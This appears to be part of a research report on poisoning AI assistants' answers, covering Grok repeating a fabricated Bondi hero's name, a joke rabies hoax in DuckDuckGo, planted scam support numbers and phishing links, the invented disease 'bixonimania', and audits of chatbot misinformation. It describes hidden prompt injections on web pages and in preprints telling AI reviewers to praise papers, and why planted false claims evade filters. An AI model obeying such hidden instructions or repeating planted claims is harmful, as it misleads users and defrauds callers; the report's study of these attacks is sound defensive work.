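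Grok may have taken the name from X posts discussing the article, without opening the article itself, so this doesn't necessarily mean that a search engine indexed a brand-new site in a few hours. Grok is part of X, where users can tag it in a post to get a reply, and it can draw on other posts. Net FM reports that Grok cited the article, but Startup Daily says Grok's replies on X never link to their sources and rarely name them. A post on X may have been more useful to an attacker than the website, though the post could refer to the website as what looked like a news report.

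At 12.20 am, five minutes before Grok's first known reply with the false name, Nathan Ruser of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute posted on X that the Crabtree story was AI-generated disinformation. Grok still gave the false name to several people over the next hour or so. Its answers then began to switch between the two names, and it later described the story as fake news from a newly created website. At about 4 am, at least three and a half hours after Ruser posted the correction on the same platform, Grok was naming Crabtree again.

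Net FM also reports that when a user told Grok the right name, Grok still answered Crabtree. Grok later gave Information Age, a technology publication, the right name and explained where the false one had come from. The news agency AAP published Atkinson's (2025) fact-check, *Website spreads falsehoods about Bondi Beach hero's identity*, on 15 December.

A careful reader could have rejected the article without knowing the man's real name. It said the prime minister visited Crabtree in hospital on Sunday morning, hours before the shooting, and it described the state's former police commissioner as still in the job. The site had only one other article, and most of its links were dead. Two AI-text detectors rated the Crabtree article as probably AI-written, but this is weaker evidence because such detectors make mistakes.

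Grok's part in spreading the story was probably small. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, names several prominent X accounts that spread false claims about al-Ahmed's background. The Crikey article suggests that Grok's replies did not travel far and that people mostly used them to support what they already believed. For example, one user posted that the hero was really Crabtree and then asked Grok who Edward Crabtree was. Like the parents searching for Ulvexa, this user supplied the attacker's term, and the reply then looked like independent confirmation.

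The reports don't show how other assistants would have answered that night. ChatGPT or Gemini might have rejected the name, failed to find the article, or repeated the name to someone who never mentioned it publicly.

### A forum joke with a news article behind it

Members of the Reddit group r/poisonai post absurd claims, hoping AI companies will collect them. According to Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*, the group dates from January 2026 and had 45,000 subscribers by the time of the incident. A favourite joke was that Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies, which members then extended to President Donald Trump. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* quotes a post that dated Trump's death to Sunday, 7 June 2026.

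The story also appeared as a news article on a site called WKNA49. The article claimed that Vance had bitten Trump on the advice of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who had promised that the infection would bring superpowers. Tom's Guide dates the article to 7 June and calls WKNA49 an official news channel. Futurism, which broke the story about DuckDuckGo, wrote more carefully that the article looked as if it came from a local broadcaster in West Virginia.

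DuckDuckGo's Search Assist writes short answers above the search results. Futurism's screenshot shows it answering the query "when did trump die of rabies" with the date 7 June and an account of the circumstances. The AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI, dates the incident to 25 June in *Incident 1644* (2026). If the WKNA49 article went online on 7 June, the answer appeared at most 18 days after publication. The delay could have been much shorter, since nobody knows who first asked the question.

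The user asked only for the date of Trump's death, which presupposed that he had died. News sites had no reason to report that the president did not have rabies, so few pages directly contradicted the joke. A user who asked who the president was would probably have got a correct answer.

DuckDuckGo says on its help page that Search Assist answers always link to one or two sources. This one linked to the WKNA49 article and an ABC News report. The ABC report, about a man in Ohio who had died of rabies, didn't mention Trump. A reader who saw the links without opening them might have thought a national broadcaster had confirmed the president's death.

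DuckDuckGo fixed the answer, said that someone had "deliberately tricked" Search Assist, and promised further updates. Some other chatbots apparently did not repeat the joke. Futurism describes group members complaining, in character, that various AI models repeatedly answered that Vance was alive and labelled the claim of his death satirical misinformation. This is only weak evidence, because the members were joking and Futurism doesn't name the models.

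Accounts differ on how the false story reached the AI answer. Tom's Guide says it came from Reddit, but neither of the answer's links went there. *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (OECD, 2026), an AI-written entry in the OECD's collection of AI incidents, blames poisoned training data, which was the group's aim. The links and the recent date suggest a web search. The distinction matters for defence because removing r/poisonai from training data would not have kept the WKNA49 article out of the search results.

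### Fake support numbers

Criminals have planted false customer-service numbers in search results for years. A caller who thinks they have reached an airline or a bank may give card details to a stranger. When such a number appears in an AI answer, the victim knows about the call and the loss, but usually not how the number got there. Security companies can find the planted pages, but often can't tell whether anyone lost money.

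Frank on Fraud's *AI Search Poisoning* describes a man who called a number from an AI answer and found fraudulent charges on his credit card the next morning. JikGuard's *Scammers have infiltrated Google's AI responses*, a repost of a 2025 article, includes a Reddit user's account of looking for the customer-care number of Swiggy Instamart, an Indian grocery service. The supposed agent asked sensible questions, then wanted to see the user's phone screen, and the user hung up. The user said only that the number came from Google, so it is unclear whether it appeared in an AI summary or an ordinary search result.

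Swiggy has no telephone support, so any number an assistant gives for it is wrong. Although the brand is very well known, the query is a data void, because the company's own pages can't compete for it unless they state that no such number exists.

Security companies have documented the planted material in more detail, but they also sell protection against it, so the table separates what they observed from what they concluded.

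| Investigator | Observed | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Aurascape | Scam airline numbers on hacked sites, YouTube and Yelp, and in AI answers | The first real campaign to target AI answers systematically |
| Graphika | A scam number from planted PDFs, shown as a main contact in an AI Overview | Users may be less suspicious when genuine advice surrounds the number |
| Dark Sourcery researchers | Planted contacts aimed at customers of 374 brands | A large campaign to put false contacts into AI answers |

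In December 2025, the AI security company Aurascape (2025) reported finding false phone numbers on hacked government and university sites, on popular WordPress blogs, and in YouTube descriptions and Yelp reviews. In one test, its researchers asked Perplexity for the official Emirates reservations number and got a scam number. Gizmodo reports that Google's AI Overviews also gave out such numbers.

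Aurascape's claim that the attackers were targeting AI is harder to verify. The same hacked pages would help a scam number rank in ordinary search, and an assistant that uses a search engine's index will receive whatever ranks well there. Some of these criminals may have been after Google users and reached AI users by accident. The harm to the caller is the same, but the attackers' intended target affects forecasts. If AI answers are only a by-product, the amount of planted material may not grow just because more people use assistants.

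In *Dial F for Fraud*, Graphika, a company that studies online manipulation, found planted phone numbers in searches for help with Apple Pay, Venmo and Cash App. The scammers were targeting people who had already lost money, wanted to report the fraud and were in a hurry to get their money back.

The largest figure comes from Israeli researchers, who named the campaign "Dark Sourcery". NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские эксперты* (2026), drawing on the magazine Israel Defense, reported on 27 September that their system had detected attacks involving 374 well-known brands, including Delta, Lufthansa, Airbnb, Chase and Wells Fargo. The attackers had published false contact details in large numbers of messages, PDFs, reviews and fake support pages, and ChatGPT, Gemini and AI Overviews sometimes presented these details as genuine. The people answering the phones would offer, for example, to change a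 ticket, then ask for card details or charge far more than the airline would.

The figure of 374 counts the brands that attackers tried to exploit, not the brands for which an assistant gave a false phone number or the people who called one. Attackers could plant pages about all 374 brands and affect the answers for only a few. Dark Sourcery also doesn't give dates for individual pages or their first appearance in an answer, so it doesn't help estimate the time from publication to answer.

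The researchers reported their findings to Google and OpenAI. Google replied that this kind of misinformation falls outside its programme for reporting security vulnerabilities. OpenAI closed the report because the results were not reliably reproducible. Guerra and colleagues did find that answers vary from day to day, but a false number that appears in one answer out of 20 can still reach many people if thousands ask. A failed attempt to reproduce the answer is therefore poor evidence that the problem has gone away. A company would need to ask the question many times and record how often the number appears.

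### Malicious links in 1.7% of answers

Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* (2026) does report a rate. In June, Netcraft, which finds and takes down phishing sites, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity ordinary questions about how to log in to the websites of some of the world's largest banks and retailers. It collected 2,905 responses containing 20,706 links. The security site SecurityLab covered the study on 7 August.

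Malicious links appeared in 1.7% of the responses (about 49) and made up 0.28% of all links (about 58). One led to a fake Kohl's shop that an assistant recommended when asked for the department store's official website. In another case, the first link in a Copilot answer led to a fake Wells Fargo login page. Perplexity returned the most malicious results, but Netcraft doesn't publish separate figures for the four assistants.

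About one response in 59 was bad, even though the questions had easy, stable answers. A large bank's login address rarely changes, and its website is easy to find through any search engine. Netcraft's earlier study, *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, found that credit unions and regional banks fared worse than global companies, so the rate could be higher for smaller institutions.

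The 1.7% rate applies to Netcraft's questions, not to users. If most of the 49 responses concerned a few brands, customers of other brands faced hardly any risk. If the affected questions were also the ones people ask most often, the average user's risk was higher than 1.7%.

The 2025 study also produced a much larger figure, 34%, but comparing it with the 1.7% doesn't show that the assistants have improved, because the two studies measured different dangers in different kinds of system. The 34% is the share of web addresses that did not belong to the brand in question. Many of those were unregistered or unused domains that a model without web search had made up, and a criminal could have registered one and waited for visitors. The 1.7% is the share of responses that included live, malicious pages already on the web.

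Netcraft concludes that criminals are using GEO and will almost certainly use it more. Its figures show that phishing pages reach AI answers, but not why. A fake login page resembles the real one and contains the words a customer would search for, so it might appear there without any optimization. Testing whether GEO is responsible would require comparing the phishing pages that assistants recommended with those they didn't. It would also help to know when each page went online, since a phishing site may be useful to its owner only briefly before someone takes it down.

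TechSpot's *PSA* (2026) reported in June that Ask Silver, a service that checks possible scams for consumers, had found fake shops in AI-generated answers as well as on the open web.

### Hidden instructions on public pages

All of these cases used false statements, but researchers have also found prompt injection on public pages. According to Cyber Security News, the security company Zscaler identified two campaigns whose pages used visible text to manipulate search engines and hidden text to address AI systems. One posed as documentation for a Python software library and tried to obtain a payment. The other imitated a well-known cryptocurrency platform.

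Cyber Security News describes the danger as more than theoretical, because some AI agents made fraudulent payments and others accepted the fake websites as trustworthy. These results came from controlled tests, which show that the pages could work on some systems but don't establish that either campaign took money from a real user. An agent that can make payments also has more ways to cause harm than an assistant that only writes an answer.

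eWeek's *'ChatGPhish' Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* explains that hidden instructions in a web page could make ChatGPT's summary of it include phishing links, false warnings or malicious QR codes. Users would see these inside ChatGPT's own interface and might trust them more than they would trust the page. Since the user chooses the page, the attacker doesn't have to wait for it to be indexed, but does have to get the user to it.

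Estimating how common hidden instructions are requires scanning a large random sample of pages, not just studying a few known campaigns. Researchers would have to pick out text meant to instruct an AI system, because websites also hide text for many innocent reasons, such as menus that open on a click and descriptions for blind users. They would then have to separate attempts to steal from pranks and research tests. Even an accurate count of pages would overstate or understate the danger to users, because most pages seldom appear in an answer and a few appear constantly. Measuring a change between 2025 and 2026 would also require applying the same method to comparable samples from both years.

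### Why a false phone number is harder to filter

A filter can look for injected instructions because legitimate pages rarely contain commands to an AI system. It can remove the suspicious passage and keep the rest of the page, usually without making the answer worse.

Nothing in a false support number itself shows that it is false. An airline's page and a scammer's page can both contain the sentence "Call our reservations team on this number", followed by telephone numbers that differ by only a few digits. To find out which number is false, the system has to compare them with a record it already trusts.

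A filter could look for indirect signs of a fake page, such as repeated keywords or an odd web address, but these also occur on honest pages. Suppose, for illustration, that an index contains 1,000 pages with airline phone numbers, and 30 of the pages list fake numbers. A filter that catches 80% of the fakes and wrongly flags 10% of the genuine pages would remove 24 fake pages and 97 genuine ones. About four out of five removed pages would be genuine, and six fakes would remain. The same problem arises whenever false pages are rare and look much like real ones.

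Netcraft cites a Fudan University study that found a similar pattern. AI search engines filtered out 99.78% of traditional search-spam attacks, but techniques designed for AI retrieval doubled the rate at which manipulated text reached the answers. The doubled rate may still be low, but the study suggests that a filter trained on the crude signs of older spam will miss some of the newer kind.

How easy it is to check a claim depends on its subject. Support numbers are among the easier cases, because an assistant can compare an airline's number with the one on the airline's own website. At 12.25 am on the night of the Bondi attack, an assistant could have found Ruser's warning and some suspicious details, but perhaps no official statement of the man's name. Nobody knows who the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists is, and an assistant should have said so, because there was no reliable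 record to check.

Attackers can also get injected instructions past filters by disguising them as ordinary prose, but the more an instruction resembles normal text, the less clear it is to the model. False claims don't involve this trade-off. In the laboratory test by Chen, Ren and colleagues, false evidence worked far more often than hidden instructions. The scammers Aurascape described also planted claims instead of instructions, though nobody outside the group knows whether they had tried both.

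### Failed attempts and the effect of coverage

Case reports greatly overrepresent successful attacks. A scammer whose number never appears in an answer has no reason to tell anyone, and a journalist whose invented page fails usually has no story. Suppose 1,000 people plant false pages, 1% succeed, and the press hears about half of the successes. The public would learn of five. It would also learn of five if only 20 people tried and half succeeded, although the chance of success would be 50 times higher.

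One failed attempt did become public because it was part of a joke. After Germain's article, Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a page claiming victory in a later hot-dog contest in Paris, but an assistant, either Google's or ChatGPT, still named Germain as champion. In the Scientific American interview, Germain suggested that the BBC article and several blog posts had given his page an advantage. Those pieces called his ranking false, but they repeated it and made it more prominent in search.

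Notopoulos also had to displace a claim that a major broadcaster had already covered, whereas Germain had written about a subject with no existing coverage. The failure may therefore show that the first false page on a subject has an advantage over the second, and it doesn't show that Germain was lucky.

News coverage can also improve an answer. On 25 February 2026, a reader commenting on Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026), a blog post about the hot-dog test, quoted Grok's reply to the test's question about hot-dog-eating journalists. Grok still called Germain the reigning champion, but added that he had made up the contest to test AI systems. Those details had clearly come from articles about the test. By then, the question measured how well an assistant summarized the news rather than how it would treat an obscure false page.

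A false answer is more likely to come to light when the claim is implausible. Anyone who reads that the president has died of rabies can see the mistake, but a reader who gets an exaggerated review of a savings account may never find out. Incident databases have the same bias when they rely on press reports, as the entry on the rabies case does, so their cases are likely to be stranger and easier to disprove than the typical false answer.

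Journalists could make their tests more informative by recording every attempt, including those that fail, and by leaving one invented page out of the published story. If an assistant stops repeating the publicized claim but still repeats the one left out of the story, the company has probably blocked a single answer, or the coverage has corrected it, and the next invented page may work just as well. If both claims disappear at about the same time, a change to the system itself is more likely.

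## Preprint servers and wikis

A preprint is a research paper posted online before peer review. An attacker can make a false claim look like science by publishing it as a preprint, and screeners mostly don't check whether the findings are true. Wikis, which are websites that readers can edit, usually check changes only after they are public, as Wikipedia's editors do with most edits.

### From submission to public page

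| Service | Checks before publication | Time until public |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Volunteer specialists and staff check the subject, format and scholarly standards | 6 to 78 hours, longer if held |
| bioRxiv | Staff, then volunteer biologists, check scope, plagiarism and possible harm to the public | Typically 24–48 hours |
| medRxiv | Staff, then volunteer clinicians, also check ethics approval and trial registration | Typically 2–4 days |
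| Preprints.org | Staff, with help from researchers, check basic content, authors' backgrounds and ethics | Usually under one working day |
| SSRN | Staff check that the paper is scholarly and in scope | Usually a few days |
| Zenodo | Generally none, with spam removed later | At once |
| Wikipedia | None for most edits | At once |

arXiv, the main server for physics, mathematics and computer science, follows a fixed timetable, *Availability of submissions*. A paper submitted just before 2 pm US Eastern time on a Tuesday can go public at 8 pm the same day. There are no announcements on Fridays or Saturdays, so a paper that just misses the Thursday or Friday deadline waits 78 hours. Moderators can also hold a paper for longer, sometimes for weeks.

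The figures for the two life-science servers come from bioRxiv (2022) and medRxiv (2022). Volunteers at both servers mainly check whether the manuscript presents research in the server's field and whether posting it could harm the public. They can do this without repeating the analysis or checking that the patients existed. bioRxiv turns down about 5% of submissions. Authors can't choose the day or hour of posting on either server, which makes both awkward for an attacker who wants to exploit breaking news.

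AI-written papers have made screening harder. infoDOCKET's *AI Content Is Tainting Preprints* (2025) cites an estimate that arXiv rejects about 2% of submissions as the work of AI, paper mills (businesses that sell fake papers) or both. bioRxiv and medRxiv together turned away more than ten formulaic manuscripts a day. These figures count only the papers that screeners caught. Screeners also have more papers to check. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* reports that arXiv received over 30,000 submissions in March 2026, twice the monthly level of 2020.

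arXiv has responded by checking authors more closely. Library Learning Space (2026) reports that since 21 January, first-time submitters have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field. An email address from a reputable institution used to be enough. The new rule makes an invented author less useful, though an attacker might still recruit a real one, much as the seller in the Fudan study used accounts with a posting history.

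Some preprint servers have worked more like wikis. PsyArXiv, a psychology server, used to publish papers immediately and moderate them later. In August 2025, the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science (2025) announced that moderators would check papers before they went public, because low-quality submissions had increased sharply. Under the old system, each paper received a DOI, a permanent identifier, as soon as it went online, so its web page remained even after moderators removed the file.

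A withdrawal also takes time to reach other services, which learn of it through normal indexing and crawling, according to bioRxiv's *Preprint withdrawals* (2023).

### A disease called bixonimania

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a disease called "bixonimania" to show students how information gets into language models. People with the disease supposedly develop pink or darkened eyelids after too much blue light from screens.

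| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-March 2024 | Two posts about the disease appear on the blogging site Medium |
| April 2024 | Copilot and Gemini describe it as real, and ChatGPT discusses whether users have it |
| 26 April 2024 | The first fake preprint goes online, 11 days after submission |
| 6 May 2024 | The second goes online, two days after submission |
| 27 November 2024 | An article in the journal *Cureus* calls the disease an emerging condition |
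| 30 March 2026 | *Cureus* retracts the article |
| 7 April 2026 | *Nature* reports the experiment |
| 10 April 2026 | Preprints.org withdraws the second preprint |

Both preprints contained plain warnings. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024) praises its model's 92% accuracy in the results section and adds in the same sentence that "this entire paper is made up". Its conclusion mentions the disease's "fictional nature", and its acknowledgements thank a professor at The Starfleet Academy for the use of a lab on the USS Enterprise. The second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), describes a trial on "fifty made-up individuals" and credits the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation for its funding.

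A specialist could have found less obvious clues. The papers define blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is mostly green, yellow and red. The second paper reports results for Fitzpatrick skin types Q and Z, but the Fitzpatrick scale has six types, numbered I to VI. The name was suspicious too, because "mania" is a psychiatric term.

However, an assistant that read only the first paper's abstract would have seen none of the explicit warnings. The abstract presents the disease as real, gives its frequency as 1 in 90,000 people and suggests the study could lead to better treatment. Search systems often pass on a short extract instead of the whole paper, so a warning in the acknowledgements may never reach the language model.

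The preprints also made the earlier blog posts look like independent support. The first preprint cites a page by "The Bixonimania Research Foundation" and links to the same Medium account, although it labels the reference as fictional. In the laboratory test by Chen, Ren and colleagues, the most successful kind of manipulation was a page imitating an authority, with two other pages citing it.

According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, some of the chatbots' replies came from questions that named bixonimania and others from questions about eyelid colour and blue light. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American, in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, that a chatbot given only the symptoms would first suggest conjunctivitis or allergies, then bixonimania after she had ruled those out and mentioned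 long hours at a screen. A patient with pink eyelids was therefore much less likely to hear about the disease than someone who already knew its name.

### What the screeners and reviewers missed

AI Central places the two preprints on SciProfiles, an academic social network, but Preprints.org's records show that it hosted both. The confusion probably arose because the publisher MDPI runs both services and, according to SciProfiles' *Help Center*, one account works for either.

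According to the first paper's record, under the invented names Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues (2024), Preprints.org received it on 15 April and approved it on 25 April. The server took far longer than its usual screening time and still approved the paper with the warnings in it. The second paper arrived on a Saturday and was public by Monday. A long wait is poor evidence of careful reading, since a paper may spend most of that time in a queue.

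medRxiv's checklist might have caught the second paper. It requires a registration number for any trial that assigns people to a treatment, and the fake trial gave none. An attacker could copy a number from a real trial, but a screener who looked it up would find a different study.

In *Preprints in the Age of AI* (2026), the Preprints.org editorial office describes its screening as basic and focused mainly on publication ethics. Since 2024 it has checked authors more closely, added rules on disclosing AI use and given its advisory board a larger role. It argues that AI developers need to distinguish preprints from peer-reviewed work. That would help, because both fake papers carried a notice that they were not peer-reviewed, and an assistant can easily leave such a notice out of its answer.

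But a peer-reviewed journal also published the claim. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024), in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, studied 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes. In their discussion, they described bixonimania as an emerging form of the condition, linked to blue light, and said that research into its mechanism was under way. An assistant that trusted only peer-reviewed articles could then still have found support for the disease.

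Osmanovic Thunström believes the citation made language models treat the disease as better established. That is plausible, but nobody has compared the same models' answers with and without the citing article. She also suspects that researchers are using AI to find references they don't read. The article doesn't show whether a chatbot supplied this reference.

The retraction notice (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026, *Retraction*) gives three irrelevant references as the reason, including one to a fictitious disease. The authors disagreed with the decision. The notice for the second preprint, headed *Withdrawn* and still listed under Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024), cites fabricated content. Preprints.org has also taken down the first preprint. The second had been online for 704 days. The first known chatbot answers came within about six and a half weeks of the Medium posts, so assistants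 could repeat claims about the disease for nearly two years before the formal corrections.

### Live search or training?

Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment to reach language models through their training data, targeting Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of web pages that many developers use for training. She told Scientific American that she noticed "immediately" that models had picked up the blogs, and also said that chatbots now take information from the internet in real time.

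The April 2024 answers more likely came from live search than from training data. They appeared within about six and a half weeks of the Medium posts, which is plenty of time for a search engine to index the posts but very little for a company to train and release a model. Copilot was part of Microsoft's Bing search engine, so it could easily have found the posts that way.

The preprints probably weren't the source of most of these answers, because the first went online only on 26 April. Unless the chatbots answered in the last five days of the month, they must have relied on the blog posts or on something in the user's question.

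Some of the quoted answers are also weak evidence that a chatbot had found any planted page. Copilot called bixonimania an "intriguing and relatively rare condition", a description a model could generate for any unfamiliar disease name. Gemini's statement that blue light causes it is much more specific, and almost certainly came from the planted material if the user hadn't mentioned blue light. The Fudan team avoided this uncertainty by questioning every assistant before publishing its posts.

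By 2025, the material had been online long enough to enter training data too. An assistant could therefore have learned of the disease through search in 2024 and through training later. Several checks could separate the two routes:

| Check | Result that points to search | Result that points to training |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the same model with search switched off | It doesn't know the disease | It still describes the disease |
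| Look up when the model's training data ends | Before March 2024 | After March 2024, though search remains possible |
| Inspect the searches and pages behind the answer | It opened a planted page | It ran no search |
| Remove the pages and wait for stored copies to expire | The claim disappears | The claim remains until a new model replaces the old one |

The first check is the most useful if the user's question doesn't give away the symptoms or the cause. Researchers could run it on open-weight models from 2024 and 2025, which anyone can download and use offline. The last check no longer works well for bixonimania. Search results now include reports of the hoax, so an assistant could give the right answer even if its model had learned the false claim in training.

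A new experiment could put a different marker in each source. The first preprint's abstract already contains a possible marker, the figure of 1 in 90,000. If the blog posts gave a different figure, an answer containing 1 in 90,000 would probably have come from the preprint. Giving each crawler its own version of a page, as Seiden and colleagues did, would also show whose crawler supplied the text.

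### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported finding hidden instructions to AI systems in 17 preprints on arXiv. Researchers at 14 institutions in eight countries had used white text or tiny fonts to tell any AI reading a paper to review it favourably or leave out its weaknesses. A professor at Waseda University in Japan defended the practice as a trap for lazy reviewers who let AI do their work.

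The organizers of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) declared that hiding instructions in a paper to obtain a favourable review was scientific misconduct. They also restricted reviewers' use of AI, so an author and a reviewer could both have broken the rules on the same paper.

arXiv's recent penalties address a different problem. CERN Courier (2026) reports that authors risk a year's suspension if a paper contains clear evidence of unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that don't exist. After the ban, a reputable peer-reviewed venue must accept their papers before arXiv will, according to Times Higher Education. This should discourage careless use of AI, but an author can write a hidden instruction deliberately in a paper with no such errors.

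The time from publication to AI answer hardly matters for this trick. A conference sends the paper directly to a reviewer, who may upload it to a chatbot, so no crawler has to find it and no search engine has to rank it. The paper doesn't have to be public, though Nikkei Asia could find these examples because the authors had also posted them on arXiv.

The aim is different too. A hidden instruction such as "Give a positive review" is meant to change the verdict on the paper that contains it, while the bixonimania papers supplied false evidence for chatbots' answers to other people's questions, such as why their eyelids are pink.

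### Copying a wiki edit before its removal

An attacker who edits an existing Wikipedia article doesn't have to wait for the page to be discovered, but the edit must be copied before a volunteer or an automated program restores the earlier version.

Live feeds can make the copying very fast. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, offers a free public stream, EventStreams, that lists edits within seconds. A search company can follow the stream and download each changed article. Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial service, sells a real-time feed that includes the articles' text, and Google was its first paying customer.

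Suppose someone inserts a false claim at noon and an editor reverts it at 12.04. A search company that follows a live feed might have the false text by 12.01. The revert also appears in the feed, so the company could have the correct text by 12.05.

Suppose another company copies the article once a day, at a random time. The false version is up for four of the day's 1,440 minutes, so the company has a 1 in 360 chance of copying it, but if it does, it keeps that version for 24 hours. Averaged over many edits, both companies hold the false text for four minutes per edit. The attacker is nearly certain to get a short opportunity from the live feed, but only occasionally gets the longer one from the daily copy.

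This equality holds only if the search company processes reverts as quickly as edits and the assistant reads the updated version. Chen, Canini and colleagues found that some assistants also keep their own copies for a day or more. If an assistant stored the article at 12.02, a four-minute edit could influence its answers until the next day, even after Wikipedia and the search company had corrected the text.

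A live feed can also help with defence. Wikimedia Enterprise supplies a score that estimates how likely an edit is to be reverted, so a customer could hold back suspicious changes while accepting routine updates.

There is very little evidence of how often any of this happens. In the best-known case, in May 2018, Google's information panel for the California Republican Party listed Nazism among the party's ideologies. Google attributed the error to vandalism of Wikipedia. The panel copied facts into a box beside the search results and did not use a language model to write the answer. The case shows that a false edit can spread beyond a wiki, but it is weak evidence of how a current assistant would treat one.

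No well-documented case appears to give both the time of a false wiki edit and the time an AI assistant first repeated it. The laboratory insertions by Zhang and colleagues don't fill this gap, because they mostly concerned Reddit and none of the text was online. Known hoaxes don't fill it either, because an assistant that repeats a years-old Wikipedia hoax may have learned it in training or found it on another site that copied the article.

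Researchers could measure the delay without planting false claims themselves. Vandals add false claims to Wikipedia every day, and its page histories record the time of each edit and revert. A program could follow the public stream of edits, pick out those that add a distinctive false name or number, and immediately start asking assistants about them. Repeating the questions after the revert would show how long the false claim lasted in the answers. Edits reverted within a few minutes would be the most informative, because an assistant that repeated one would almost certainly have obtained it in that time.

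## Audits of chatbots on recent false news

An audit puts the same questions to several assistants and counts the wrong answers, so it can measure an error rate, which incident reports can't. The Crabtree case, for example, shows that Grok gave out a false name, but not how often assistants repeat such claims. Recent audits suggest that the leading chatbots reject most false stories from state propaganda. But the stories are usually days or months old, so fact-checkers have had time to publish corrections.

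### NPR's 30 questions

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, from August 2026, describes a test that the American broadcaster ran with NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods and rates news sites. NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives that were spread by Russia, China, Iran or their allies and first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. For each narrative, the researchers wrote a neutral question about whether the event had happened and a second question that assumed it had. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June, pro-Kremlin accounts blamed Ukraine, so the second question was why Ukraine had bombed it.

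In mid-July, NewsGuard put the questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. NPR entered them into Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and the Russian search engine Yandex, and collected the AI summaries that the first three showed above their results.

NPR checked whether each answer opened with an accurate reply or a challenge to the premise, whether it accurately analysed the claim or its sources at any point, and whether it reached the right conclusion. NPR classed answers that did all three as debunks, those that did none as complete fails, and the rest as muddled.

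The chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time on average, and all six rejected the monastery claim. The AI summaries debunked a majority, but a smaller share than the chatbots did. Google's AI Overviews appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and were right most of the time. Bing's summaries appeared for fewer than half and mostly failed. DuckDuckGo's fell between the two in how often they appeared and how often they were right.

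NPR concluded that the chatbots did surprisingly well, because researchers had feared that states were poisoning AI answers, yet the chatbots failed less often than ordinary search results. They did so even though the standard for search was lenient. A search engine failed only if every relevant result on its first page repeated the falsehood uncritically, so it could pass with one link to useful background, even if a user might never open it. The AI summaries, unlike the chatbots, failed more often than the search results.

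Some chatbot answers were partly right but might not have helped a reader. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine Le Point. The magazine had published no such story, and the claim came from a video impersonating it. Meta AI said it had found no official confirmation, but only in its sixth paragraph and again at the end. NPR didn't count answers like this as debunks.

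Google objected that the questions were rare and that many "failed" answers offered useful context and links. The first point is fair, since the three-quarters figure applies to NPR's questions and not to what people usually ask. The 180 answers, from six chatbots asked 30 questions each, also concern only 15 stories. If the chatbots tend to fail on the same stories, the margin of error could be as large as 20 percentage points.

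### From 18% to 35% in a year

NewsGuard had reached a much more negative conclusion a year earlier. According to its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of their answers in August 2025, up from 18% in August 2024. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) lists the highest rates as 57% for Inflection's Pi and 47% for Perplexity. Gemini's rate rose from 7% to 17%, while Claude's didn't change.

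In NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor*, analysts pick ten false claims and write three prompts about each: a neutral question, a leading question, and a "malign actor" prompt meant to make the chatbot produce misinformation. An answer that repeats the claim with only a note of caution counts as misinformation.

NewsGuard blames web search for the rise. In August 2024 the chatbots declined to answer 31% of the prompts. A year later they answered all of them, sometimes from unreliable pages, and the share of false claims they debunked also rose, from 51% to 65%. Among the prompts they answered, the share of false answers rose from 26% to 35%, a much smaller increase than when refusals are counted. This comparison is imperfect, because in 2024 the chatbots may have refused the questions they were most likely to get wrong.

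The results also depend heavily on the month chosen. The table adds the first audit, reported in MediaPost's *NewsGuard Launches Monitor To Measure AI-Powered Misinformation*; the June 2025 audit, from Talbot and Olson's *AI False Claims Monitor* (2025); and NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025).

| Audit | Repeated the claim | Declined to answer | Debunked it |
|---|---|---|---|
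| July 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

The share of false answers rose by 15 points between July and August 2025, almost as much as in the whole year to August. If NewsGuard had compared July 2024 with July 2025, it would have reported a fall from 30% to 20%. Each audit uses only ten claims, so a few difficult ones can change the result a lot. The audits are therefore weak evidence that chatbots became twice as likely to mislead, although they are good evidence that chatbots stopped refusing to answer.

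NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the subject, since AI developers can use its data as guardrails for their models, according to its press release (NewsGuard, 2025). The *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (NewsGuard, 2026) reports a false share of just over 28% for January 2026.

### Can the two audits be compared?

Chatbots debunked 65% of the claims in NewsGuard's August 2025 audit and about 75% of those in NPR's July 2026 test. The difference is weak evidence that chatbots improved, because they had also debunked 75% in NewsGuard's July 2025 audit, and NPR's test was probably easier.

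NPR used no malign prompts. If a chatbot erred on 20% of neutral questions, 30% of leading ones and 55% of malign prompts, its error rate would be 35% under NewsGuard's method and 25% under NPR's. NPR also tested only six chatbots, leaving out Pi and Perplexity, which had done worst in August 2025.
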